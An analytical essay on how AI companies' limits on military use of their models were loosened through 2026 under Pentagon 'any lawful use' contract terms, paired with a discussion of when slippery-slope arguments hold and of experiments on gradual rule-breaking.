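# When AI Developers' Restrictions on Military Use Erode Step by Step

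## Military-use restrictions and how they are changed

A military-use restriction is a limit that a company building large AI models places on what armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with them. It can be in a statement of principles, a contract or the software itself. At the start of 2024 most large developers had one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, still banned "military and warfare" uses that January, and Google had pledged not to build AI whose main purpose was to injure people. By May 2026 most of these companies had accepted Pentagon terms that let the military use their models for anything the law permits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the supply chain.

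Some critics see the loosening of military-use restrictions as a slippery slope, in which each change made the next one easier to accept. Other observers think the companies changed their minds for the reasons they gave, or that one powerful customer pushed them all at the same time. The record is hard to interpret partly because a company usually has several restrictions, in different documents and systems, and can loosen one without changing the others.

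### The layers of a restriction

In its public principles, the most general layer, a company states what it will and will not build. Its usage policy is more specific and contains the published rules that customers accept when they use its models. A company may also negotiate an exception that gives a particular customer looser terms while the public policy stays the same. Contract clauses set the terms of one sale and can repeat, narrow or cancel the usage policy. Technical safeguards work inside the product. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers) and have staff review logs. A company can draw a red line, a use it says it will refuse whatever the customer offers, in any of these layers, and how effective the red line is depends a good deal on the layer.

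| Layer | Who can change it | Would outsiders notice? | Can the company detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public principles | The company alone | Yes, if someone compares old and new text | It knows its own projects, but principles bind no customer |
| Usage policy | The company alone | Usually, for the same reason | Only where it can see how customers use the model |
| Negotiated exception | The company and one customer | Rarely, unless one of them discloses it | Only where it can see that customer's use |
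| Contract clause | Both parties, though the government can end the contract | Only through disclosure, a leak or a records request | Only with access to logs or reports from the customer |
| Technical safeguards | Whoever controls the running system | Hardly ever, on a classified network | Often, since monitoring is one of the safeguards |

Military AI contracts are very hard for outsiders to see. For its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages on deals that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Officials had blacked out the descriptions of work that later amendments added. In OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026, they blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight". The released papers for Google and xAI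 had no such section, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the oversight section in OpenAI's contract gives anyone the power to stop anything.

Suppliers also have difficulty detecting breaches. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. Anthropic's models also reach the military through an intermediary, the defence software company Palantir, whose Maven Smart System runs Claude on classified networks. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that when a developer supplies an integrator in this way, a separate commercial agreement between the two may govern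 use in the field. The developer's own contract with the government may then have little effect on how the military uses the model.

If the company does find a breach, an ordinary federal contract usually requires it to keep working during the dispute, and it can usually win only money, months or years later. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract outside the main procurement rules, which give the supplier only the dispute rights it negotiated. The company may also be unable to withdraw its model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude running until it had a replacement.

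Technical safeguards therefore look like the strongest layer, and OpenAI defends its own deal largely on that ground. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls access and monitoring, that staff with security clearances stay involved and that it can update its classifiers. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection, because software can block a use as it happens, but she also asks which would prevail if the software blocked something the contract allows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported on documents in which the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Both the Pentagon and OpenAI say that these were drafts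 and that the final contract has no such provision, so the documents are evidence only of what the Pentagon wanted at some stage.

### The any-lawful-use clause

Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, made that preference official in a 9 January 2026 memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Most of its six pages are about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Two sentences near the end deal with vendors' restrictions. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and directed the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract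 for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July 2026.

An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. Suppose a vendor's usage policy forbids customers to profile Americans using location data sold by brokers. If the law lets an agency buy and analyse that data, the clause overrides the policy and the agency may use the model to do it. Hegseth's other sentence seems to go further, because a trained refusal or a classifier can also limit a lawful use. Tillipman reads it as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

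The clause also changes who interprets the remaining limits. Anthropic reportedly asked for explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and for the power to enforce them itself. OpenAI accepted any lawful use as the baseline and described similar limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. The government interprets its own legal authorities, and during an operation it may be the only party able to do so. If its lawyers change their view of what a surveillance statute allows, OpenAI's limit changes too, and the company can object only afterwards.

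Of the four companies with July 2025 contracts, each worth up to $200 million, OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted follow-up agreements by May 2026 to put their models on classified networks. Altman said OpenAI's bargaining power was limited partly because he had expected xAI to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Anthropic declined to sign a follow-up agreement without its two prohibitions, and on 27 February Hegseth had it designated a supply chain risk, a few hours before OpenAI announced its deal.

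It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished its standard clause by the July deadline. It issued contract templates for AI purchases on 20 October, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes them as carrying out a different instruction, President Trump's order that language models in government be truthful and ideologically neutral.

The president has meanwhile adopted the policy behind the clause. On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the military. He told agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, disable it, or materially change it without government approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, but may grant waivers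 of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the termination rule as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", but the rule could restrict companies more than the clause does, because a vendor-controlled classifier that blocks a request prevents use, and OpenAI's main protection is such a system.

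The demand for any lawful use was negotiable, at least where the customer was not the military. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published its draft *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*. The draft let agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". Lawyers at the firm Jenner & Block had flagged both terms as a significant worry for contractors, and their note *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* records that the GSA dropped them in its next draft. The final clause took effect on 19 October and mainly protects government data, but it overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final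 Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

When a company accepts any lawful use, its limit on autonomous weapons is only as strict as the rules that already bind the Pentagon. The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

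The directive sets which weapons need an extra review by senior officials before development, but it neither forbids nor permits any type of weapon. According to an analysis on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon mistake it for a ban on weapons that fire on their own. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", and a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

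The key phrase deliberately has no formal definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 US statement at the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the setting in which a weapon operates, its function, the time available to engage and the ways it might fail, among other things. To show how flexible the phrase is, Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A human chose the original formation, but it is uncertain whether that choice still covers hunting the tanks one by one. Tan reads the directive as meaning that the military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said that it isn't deploying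 them.

The Pentagon's last known revision of the directive dates from 25 January 2023 and left its core unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* by the department's own reporter (Garamone, 2023). In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a further update within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a yearly review after that. The work was under way in July, and it is unclear whether a new version has come out. If a contract borrows its limit from the directive, that limit can change, because the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without Congress or the vendor. OpenAI says that its agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which would tie it to the 2023 text, but Tillipman notes that outsiders cannot assess how that freeze works without the full agreement.

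### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case for its terms starts with democratic control. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, arguing that one private company cannot control the US military's rules. Voters can remove a president, and commanders answer to civilian leaders and the law, whereas a chief executive answers to a board and investors. There is also a practical worry that a vendor able to switch off a system during an operation has a power over soldiers' lives that suppliers of trucks or ammunition lack.

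Companies that keep restrictions rely on the ordinary freedom of a supplier to decide what it sells and for what use. If a vendor declines, the government can buy elsewhere. Judge Rita Lin largely took this view on 27 August 2026, when she struck down the measures against Anthropic. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), she held that the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and drop its models, but may not punish the company beyond the contract by branding it a security risk and telling military contractors to shun it. In a separate case under another statute, a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, holding that national security grounds justified excluding Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to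 rehear that case, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026).

These two positions are partly compatible, since a government can be entitled to decide how it uses force while a company is entitled not to supply the means. They conflict over the control a vendor keeps after the sale and over what the government may do to a vendor that refuses. The company's argument is weaker when the government has fewer alternatives. Toh and Mullins report that months after the ban the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and a refusal in those conditions starts to resemble a veto. The government's argument also has a weakness, because it relies on the word "lawful", and where the operative rule is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, letting the law decide comes close to letting the customer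 decide.

Some critics trust neither party. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the risks of their own products, and that independent assessors should do it instead. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle the questions now left to contracts, because a contract binds only its signatories. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A statute would bind every vendor, including those with no red lines, and the Pentagon could not amend it alone.

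## When a slippery-slope argument is sound

Someone who makes a slippery-slope argument claims that people should refuse an acceptable step A because taking it makes an unacceptable outcome B more likely. B does not have to resemble A or be certain to follow. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) uses the term whenever a decision that someone finds appealing materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision that person opposes. The words "other people" matter because the people who decide on A are often not the ones who will decide on B.

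The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, break a slippery-slope argument into an acceptable first decision, a clearly unacceptable later one, and a process by which accepting the first makes people more likely to accept the second. They call the later decision the "danger case", a term from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who also required only that the first decision make the danger case more likely in his 1985 article.

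In *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates*, Mayo reviews how Schauer distinguished slippery-slope arguments from similar arguments. One of these is the argument from excess breadth, that a proposed rule already covers the bad case. Someone who opposes an any-lawful-use clause because it lets an agency analyse Americans' location data is making this kind of argument, since the clause permits the analysis as soon as both sides sign. A slippery-slope argument, by contrast, concerns a decision that nobody has taken yet. Mayo adds that there must be intermediate cases between the first step and the feared outcome.

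The philosopher Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, sets a stricter standard. The steps must pass through a grey zone where the person taking them loses the ability to stop, at a point nobody can identify beforehand. His main example is a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin even once. This standard is too strict for most company policies, because a company can usually rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes, and the worry is that it won't. Walton's version fits better where a customer comes to depend on the product. Under President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, a vendor could lose the power to withdraw its model without noticing when that happened.

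### When the argument is a fallacy

Trudy Govier's *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?* distinguishes four kinds of argument that go by the name and holds that two of them need not contain any logical error, although logic textbooks have long listed the slippery slope among the fallacies. Walton's 1992 book, which van der Burg (1993) reviewed in *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, similarly holds that even incorrect uses are seldom fallacies. Bad slippery-slope arguments mostly fail because their evidence is weak, in a few recognisable ways.

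Many slippery-slope arguments name no mechanism that would lead from the first step to the last. In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, and opponents called this a first step towards designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton calls the exchange a stalemate that the opponents could break only by describing the steps in between. The magazine's reply is not decisive either, because the opponents only had to show that approving one procedure made approving others more likely. But until someone describes the steps, there is no basis for judging whether it did.

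Another error is to assume that one step caused another because it came first. Gun confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia. Volokh thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, because the authorities knew where to look, but he concedes that nobody can be sure it helped cause the confiscation. Similarly, if an AI company allows one military use in January and a more dangerous one in December, we can't tell from the dates alone whether the first decision led to the second, one outside pressure caused both, or the two were unrelated.

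The last common error is to conclude that two things are the same because no clear line separates them. Many products fall between software that schedules fuel trucks and software that picks targets, and nobody can point to the one where support for a war becomes fighting it, but the two ends still differ. Some textbooks call this mistake the argument of the beard, because no particular number of hairs makes a beard and yet some men plainly have one.

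Vague boundaries can still produce a real slide. Rizzo and Whitman imagine cases on a scale from 0, which should clearly be refused, to 1, which should clearly be allowed. Decision-makers follow precedent and treat two cases as similar if they differ by less than 0.1. They allow a case at 0.95, then one at 0.90, then one at 0.85. After seventeen steps they allow a case at 0.10, which they should clearly refuse. Each comparison is correct, but they wrongly assume that a chain of similar cases makes the last similar to the first. A reviewer who compares each request with the last one approved, and never with the original rule, can end up approving something the rule clearly forbids without noticing.

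A person who predicts that officials will lose track of the difference between A and B may be right, even though it would be a logical mistake to say that there is no difference. Volokh likewise says that what matters is whether other people are likely to draw the line, however easy it may be to draw. Rizzo and Whitman expect more slippage where the key terms are vague, where they are hard to apply to facts, and where the people applying them disagree about what the rule is for. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague by design, and it may have the other two weaknesses as well.

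Rizzo and Whitman argue that A may change the incentives of the people who later decide on B, and that no single "we" makes both decisions. They are answering a common objection to slope arguments, that if B is bad, people can refuse it when it comes up. They call this the automaton objection because it accuses the arguer of treating future decision-makers as machines. An executive who allows a limited use in 2024 may have left by 2026, and a successor will decide the next request with a different budget, staff and customer.

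### How much extra probability is enough

Even a real slope may not be a good reason to refuse A. Volokh breaks the choice into how much one likes A, how much one dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. Put as arithmetic, slope grounds justify refusing A if

[P(B given A) − P(B given not A)] × harm of B > benefit of A

where P stands for probability. Suppose that A has a benefit of 10 and B a harm of 100, in whatever units the decision-maker uses. If the probability of B is 0.25 with A and 0.05 without it, A adds 0.20. Multiplied by 100 this gives an expected harm of 20, which is more than 10, so the decision-maker should refuse. If the probability of B without A is 0.22, then A adds only 0.03 and the expected harm is 3, so the decision-maker should accept. B is just as likely after A in both cases. People who warn of a slope often give only that first probability, and it cannot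 settle the matter.

Both pairs of numbers could describe the same request. Suppose an army asks a company for a modest exception, and the company fears its model will end up choosing targets. The probability that the company's own model chooses targets might rise from 0.05 to 0.25, while the probability that some company's model does might rise only from 0.22 to 0.25, because other vendors are willing. The company's answer depends on whether it cares about its own part in the harm or about the harm itself. Many arguments over whether a refusal achieves anything are about which of these matters.

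Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so the formula is more useful for finding how much A would have to raise the probability of B for the added expected harm to outweigh A's benefit. If A's benefit is 10 and B's harm is 100, the threshold is 0.10. An opponent of A therefore has to believe that A makes B more than ten percentage points more likely, a claim specific enough for others to dispute.

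Long chains need particular care because they can be improbable even when each step is likely. If getting from A to B takes five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the one before it has happened, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Each added step makes the story more detailed but less probable. However, 0.33 is only the probability that events take this exact path. If other routes also lead to B, the probability of reaching B is higher.

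Other routes to B strengthen the case against A only if they open up because of A. If B also has an independent 0.10 chance of happening whether or not anyone takes step A, its probability rises to about 0.39 with A and 0.10 without A, so the difference falls from 0.33 to about 0.29.

### Cheaper next steps

Volokh's main contribution is a catalogue of ways that A can make B more likely. He wrote about legislators, voters and judges, and said that much of the analysis might also apply to executive decisions. In a company, unlike a legislature, a few people decide, often in private, and can reverse themselves quickly. The examples that follow show how his mechanisms could work in an invented AI company whose usage policy bans all military use. An army asks for an exception so that it can use the company's model to plan supply deliveries. The exception is A, and permission for every lawful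 military use, including help with choosing targets, is B.

On a cost-lowering slope, A pays for something that B also needs. Running a model for an army may require computers on a classified network, staff with security clearances and engineers who know how the customer works. Once a logistics contract has paid for these, using the model for targeting costs little extra, even if nobody has changed their mind about right and wrong. Volokh's own example is gun registration, which gives the authorities a list of addresses to search if they later ban guns. He suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal powers any first step creates, and what else these would make easier.

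Volokh uses a vote to show how this can happen, and the same can be done for the invented company. Suppose its decision-makers fall into three groups. One, with 40% of the votes, always prefers less military use, and another, with 35%, always prefers more. The remaining 25% want the logistics exception. They would reject going straight from the ban to all lawful uses, partly because they have doubts about targeting and partly because the company would have to pay for secure hosting itself. The army will pay for the hosting, but only as part of a logistics contract. Once the army has paid, the middle group will accept all lawful uses.

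| Group | Share of votes | Ban to exception | Exception to all lawful uses | Ban straight to all lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers less military use | 40% | Against | Against | Against |
| Wants the exception | 25% | For | For, once the hosting exists | Against |
| Always prefers more military use | 35% | For | For | For |
| Total in favour | | 60% | 60% | 35% |

The exception passes with 60%, and a policy of allowing all lawful uses then passes with 60%, although 65% opposed adopting it directly. Only 40% now want to go back. The slope argument is as strong as it can be in this example, because the policy is certain to pass after the exception and cannot pass without it. If the middle group had kept its first ranking, the second vote would have failed 65% to 35% and the exception would have held. Volokh accepts that slopes are unlikely among fully informed people with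 fixed preferences of this simple kind, which economists call single-peaked.

If the middle group opposed the jump only because of the cost, it has no reason for regret, because someone else paid. But if its members thought targeting was wrong and went along because the equipment was already there, they ended up with an outcome they would have voted down at the start. A slope argument should have been aimed at these members before the first vote, since the 40% needed no persuading.

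In Volokh's original version, one group of voters regrets the first vote because another group shifts after it. He imagines a city deciding whether to install street cameras, where a change needs at least 55% support. Of the voters, 42% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives, 14% want only plain cameras, and 26% want as little surveillance as possible. The other 18% think cameras are too expensive, but would want full use of them if the city bought them anyway. Plain cameras pass with 56%, and face recognition and archiving then pass with 60%, though they would have won only 42% if proposed first. The 14% who wanted only plain cameras never changed their minds, but their votes helped bring about the result they liked least.

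### Other ways one step leads to the next

Some people would rather have either extreme than a compromise that seems to treat like cases differently. Volokh calls the result an equality slippery slope. His example is a voucher scheme that pays for secular private schools but not religious ones. In his figures, a scheme covering all private schools would win only 50% of the vote if proposed at the start, but 60% once the secular-only scheme exists, because some voters who wanted no vouchers dislike discrimination even more. Similarly, the invented company might let the army's supply corps use its model, and then the navy, an allied government and an intelligence agency might ask why their own lawful work is excluded. Executives who preferred the ban might decide that one rule for everybody is fairer than allowing only some military uses. The pressure is probably weaker in a company than in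 a court, because judges have to give reasons for their distinctions and a company does not.

A middle position can also fail because it is too much work to apply, which is Volokh's administration-cost slope. The company's reviewers would have to decide many questions such as whether planning fuel deliveries for a bombing raid counts as logistics, often without seeing the classified details. After a year of disputes, the managers might adopt "any lawful use" simply because the customer's lawyers would then decide these questions. According to Volokh, the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the rule that leaves obscenity unprotected by the First Amendment, partly because the justices found the test for obscenity hard to administer.

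When most people speak of a slippery slope, they mean the attitude-altering kind, in which people come to think A was right because it exists. Volokh thinks this is often a reasonable shortcut. People without the time or knowledge to judge a question take the current rule as evidence that someone competent has already done so. He expects the effect to be strongest where the subject is complicated, people trust the institution that made the rule, and few already have firm opinions. New employees of the invented company might meet all three conditions. They would see military logistics in the list of permitted uses and assume that the company had settled the ethics of working for armies.

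People also tend to remember a decision without its limits. In 1979 the Supreme Court let police record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. One reason was that telephone users know the phone company keeps such records, because they see long-distance calls listed on their bills. When Congress debated tracking people's use of the internet after the attacks of September 2001, both sides mostly accepted the ruling as correct and no longer discussed that reason, although it did not fit the internet. Similarly, the invented company might justify its logistics exception because a human planner checks every delivery, but three years later its staff might remember only that the company works with the army.

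A first step can also make the next one look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, intelligence analysis is at the far end of the range for the invented company under a ban, but in the middle once the policy allows logistics and someone has proposed targeting. People can also misread a good result after A. They may credit it to A when it had another cause, or take the lack of an accident as proof of safety, a habit close to what the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance.

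Small-change tolerance works without persuading anybody. Each change is too minor to be worth a fight, so nobody adds them up. Volokh argues that this can be sensible for each person, because time is short, it is easier to defer to institutions that are usually right, and people who object to trifles look like extremists. Reporters also lose interest, and he thinks few would cover the sixth or seventh step. The invented company might change "logistics" to "logistics and maintenance", then to "operational support", then to "support for lawful operations", each time in a routine update with a dozen other edits. Volokh presents small-change tolerance as a plausible pattern, and psychologists have since run experiments to test whether people overlook gradual misconduct more readily than abrupt misconduct.

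A first step can also change who has a say. In Volokh's example of a political-power slope, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%, so the ban loses with 47.5%. A law requiring costly safety classes then discourages new buyers, until owners are only 40% of the public. The ban now wins with 53%, though nobody has changed sides. At the invented company, engineers who object to military work might resign after the logistics deal, and the company might hire a defence sales team whose jobs depend on further contracts. A staff survey would then show more support for military work, even if nobody had changed their mind.

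Political momentum concerns how strong a side looks, whatever its real strength. Most legislators do not know how much opposing a lobby would hurt them, so they guess from its latest win or defeat. After the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, supporters of gun control hoped for further laws because the National Rifle Association no longer looked unbeatable. If the invented company gave way on logistics after months of saying that it never would, the army might conclude that the company's other refusals were negotiable, and employees who had campaigned for the ban might conclude that campaigning was useless.

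Several of these mechanisms can operate together. Some first steps, however, make B less likely. For example, a company that works on logistics might learn enough about military practice to write a firmer rule on targeting than it could have before. Investigators can use Volokh's catalogue to decide what to look for, but it does not estimate how often slippery slopes occur. Volokh called for historical and statistical research to find out.

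### The cost of refusing

A person who refused every step that might lead to something bad would refuse nearly everything. Volokh gives the example of creating a police department, which may lead to arming it, then to officers who shoot innocent people, and eventually to a police state. All of this has happened in some countries, but nearly every society has police because doing without them is worse. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette goes further in *Living on a Slippery Slope*. He grants that some slope arguments are cogent, but thinks it prudent to avoid them in moral and political debate, because people mainly use them to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change.

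Refusing A can have bad effects, and B may be one of them. Volokh notes that blocking a modest measure can anger the public into demanding a drastic one. If the invented company turned down the logistics request, the army might sign with a vendor that sets no limits. The arithmetic includes this risk, which raises the probability of B without A. It could raise that probability above the probability of B with A, and the slope argument would then count in favour of A.

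People also lose something when they reject a good A only because they cannot trust others to stop there. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and he looks for ways to make the first step safer. A city can buy cameras that do not work with face-recognition software. Opponents of B can insist on a sound method of evaluation while their votes for A still matter. A constitutional right that rules out B can make A easier to accept for people who fear B.

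Rizzo and Whitman consider supermajority rules. In the example of the three groups, suppose the company required a two-thirds vote for anything beyond logistics. With 60% support, the logistics exception would still pass but the move to all lawful uses would fail, so the middle group could vote for what it wanted without risk. Rizzo and Whitman warn, however, that a dispute over applying a rule can turn into a dispute over the rule itself. If a simple majority can repeal the two-thirds requirement, the 60% who want all lawful uses can repeal it first.

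Who proposes A also matters. Volokh defends what he calls the ad hominem heuristic, which is to be wary of small proposals from a group that openly wants a large one, because the group may know better than its audience what will follow. By this reasoning, a Pentagon request for a logistics exception deserved more suspicion after Hegseth's any-lawful-use memo than the same request would have deserved from a customer with no such aim. Volokh admits that the heuristic can poison debate, and treats it as a presumption that a good enough proposal can overcome.

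### Five questions for a real case

Someone deciding on A has to guess what will follow, while someone studying a past case knows the order of events and has to explain it. The history of a company's restrictions can be tested with five questions.

1. Were there distinct, dated steps in one direction? Archived copies of policies, signed contracts and public announcements can answer this. The count has to include any tightening, since a record that moves both ways is poor evidence of a slope, and it should leave out new wording that permits the same uses as before. Negotiated exceptions cause trouble here because outsiders often learn of them long after both sides have signed. The order in which the steps became public may not be the order in which the company took them.

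2. Which mechanism links the steps? Each one leaves its own kind of trace. A cost-lowering slope should show up in budgets, or in a decision to reuse systems that an earlier contract paid for. For an equality slope there should be customers asking for terms that others already had, and for a political-power slope there should be departures and new hires between one decision and the next. The best evidence is a document in which the people taking the later step rely on the earlier one. If there is no such trace, all that remains is the sequence.

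3. Would the later step have come anyway, through a common cause? This amounts to estimating the probability of B without A, which nobody can observe directly. Comparison helps. If companies that never took the first step made the second at about the same time, or if the customer was already demanding B before anyone agreed to A, an outside pressure is the simpler explanation. The comparison is imperfect because companies watch one another, and one firm's loosening may itself be part of the pressure on the next. A common cause and a slope can also both be at work, and the question is then how much each contributed.

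4. Was there a stopping point, and did it hold? A stopping point is a limit between A and B that people can recognise and have reason to defend. Rizzo and Whitman compare a rule that spares murderers from execution if their IQ is 70 or below, which invites the question why not 69, with a limit on abortion at the development of a functioning cerebral cortex, which has a reason behind it. An arbitrary limit can survive if it is hard to change, as the American voting age of 18 does because it is in the Constitution. The useful evidence is whether the company wrote the limit down before anyone pressed it, whether it gave up something valuable to keep it, and whether it later moved it. A limit that no customer has ever pushed against is weak evidence either way.

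5. Was it erosion or revision? A revision is a change made for reasons that would justify it whatever steps had come before, and in erosion the earlier steps help to bring about the later ones. One test is to remove every mention of earlier exceptions from the company's explanation and see whether the rest would have persuaded the people who wrote the original ban. Reasons recorded before the decision count for more than reasons published after it. Rizzo and Whitman discuss an objection, which they call presentism, that bears on this question. People who come to accept B may have learned something, and it would be wrong to assume that their earlier opinion was the better one. Their answer is that the earlier decision may also have shaped the circumstances in which the new opinion seems right. A sincere change of mind can therefore be a product of erosion, and an executive's sincerity does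 not settle the question. It takes evidence of what changed between the two decisions, such as a new threat or a better-tested model on one side, or on the other a contract that the company could no longer afford to lose.

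## Experiments on gradual and abrupt rule-breaking

Volokh's suggestion that people let small changes pass is a psychological claim that researchers can test. They lead one group of participants to a large departure from a rule in small steps, offer another group the same departure all at once, and count how many in each group go along with it. The results conflict, and the study whose setup most resembles a company reviewing a customer's requests has lost the support of one of its two authors.

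### Approving someone else's inflated numbers

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, showed people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. Participants approved or rejected each estimate, and to approve one they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in round eleven. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round, passing the 10% limit in round four and reaching the same $14 in round eleven. Both groups then saw identical estimates until round sixteen.

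In the first experiment the approvers had a conflict of interest. They earned 4% of any estimate they approved and nothing for a rejection, but a computer checked one approval in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was bad. Approving a bad $14 estimate earned them 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, so dishonesty was slightly profitable on average. Later experiments changed the incentives.

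| How approvers earned money | Participants | Approved inflated estimates after a gradual rise | Approved them after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved estimates, risk of a fine | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| Same, but with only two inflated estimates to judge | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| Same as the first experiment, repeated | 73 | 56% | 32% |
| Fixed fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| $1 for each correct judgment | 65 | 19% | 3% |

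The gap persisted even when participants earned money only by being right, and Gino and Bazerman concluded that people partly fail to notice a gradual decline. In the second experiment, participants estimated the last four jars themselves. The gradual group's average was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23, which suggests that the gradual group had come to believe some of the inflation. The abrupt group also got used to the sudden jump. In the first experiment, only 3% of that group approved the first $14 estimate, but 37% approved the last.

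These numbers are no longer good evidence. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record where their shared data came from, Max Bazerman reports that Gino helped collect the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that he had joined a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The paper also reports a test on 200 observations in the second experiment, though 74 people judging two estimates each make only 148. The data might explain the discrepancy, and it may be a simple slip, since the difference is still significant with 148.

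The misconduct case against Gino does not involve the 2009 paper. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, introduced evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. Harvard later revoked Gino's tenure, the first time it had done this to a faculty member, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025). Gino denies wrongdoing. No investigation seems to have found the 2009 data false, but a failed replication by one of the paper's own authors is reason enough to set the result aside.

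### People's own cheating

The other experiments are about people who cheat for their own gain. *The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four of them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which 73 students solved maths problems over three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers see who had taken too much. One group could earn 25 cents per correct answer in the first round, $1 in the second and $2.50 in the third. A second group could earn nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third, and a third group could earn $2.50 throughout.

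*How Unethical Behavior Becomes Habit* (Gino, Ordóñez and Welsh, 2014) reports that half of the gradual group cheated in the first round and 60% in the last, compared with about 30% of the group that faced the temptation suddenly. (Gino helped write that article but was not an author of the experiments.) If the three groups were of equal size, the difference in the last round comes to about seven people. Practice at cheating does not seem to explain the gradual group's higher rate, because the group on $2.50 throughout had just as many chances to cheat and did so at half the rate.

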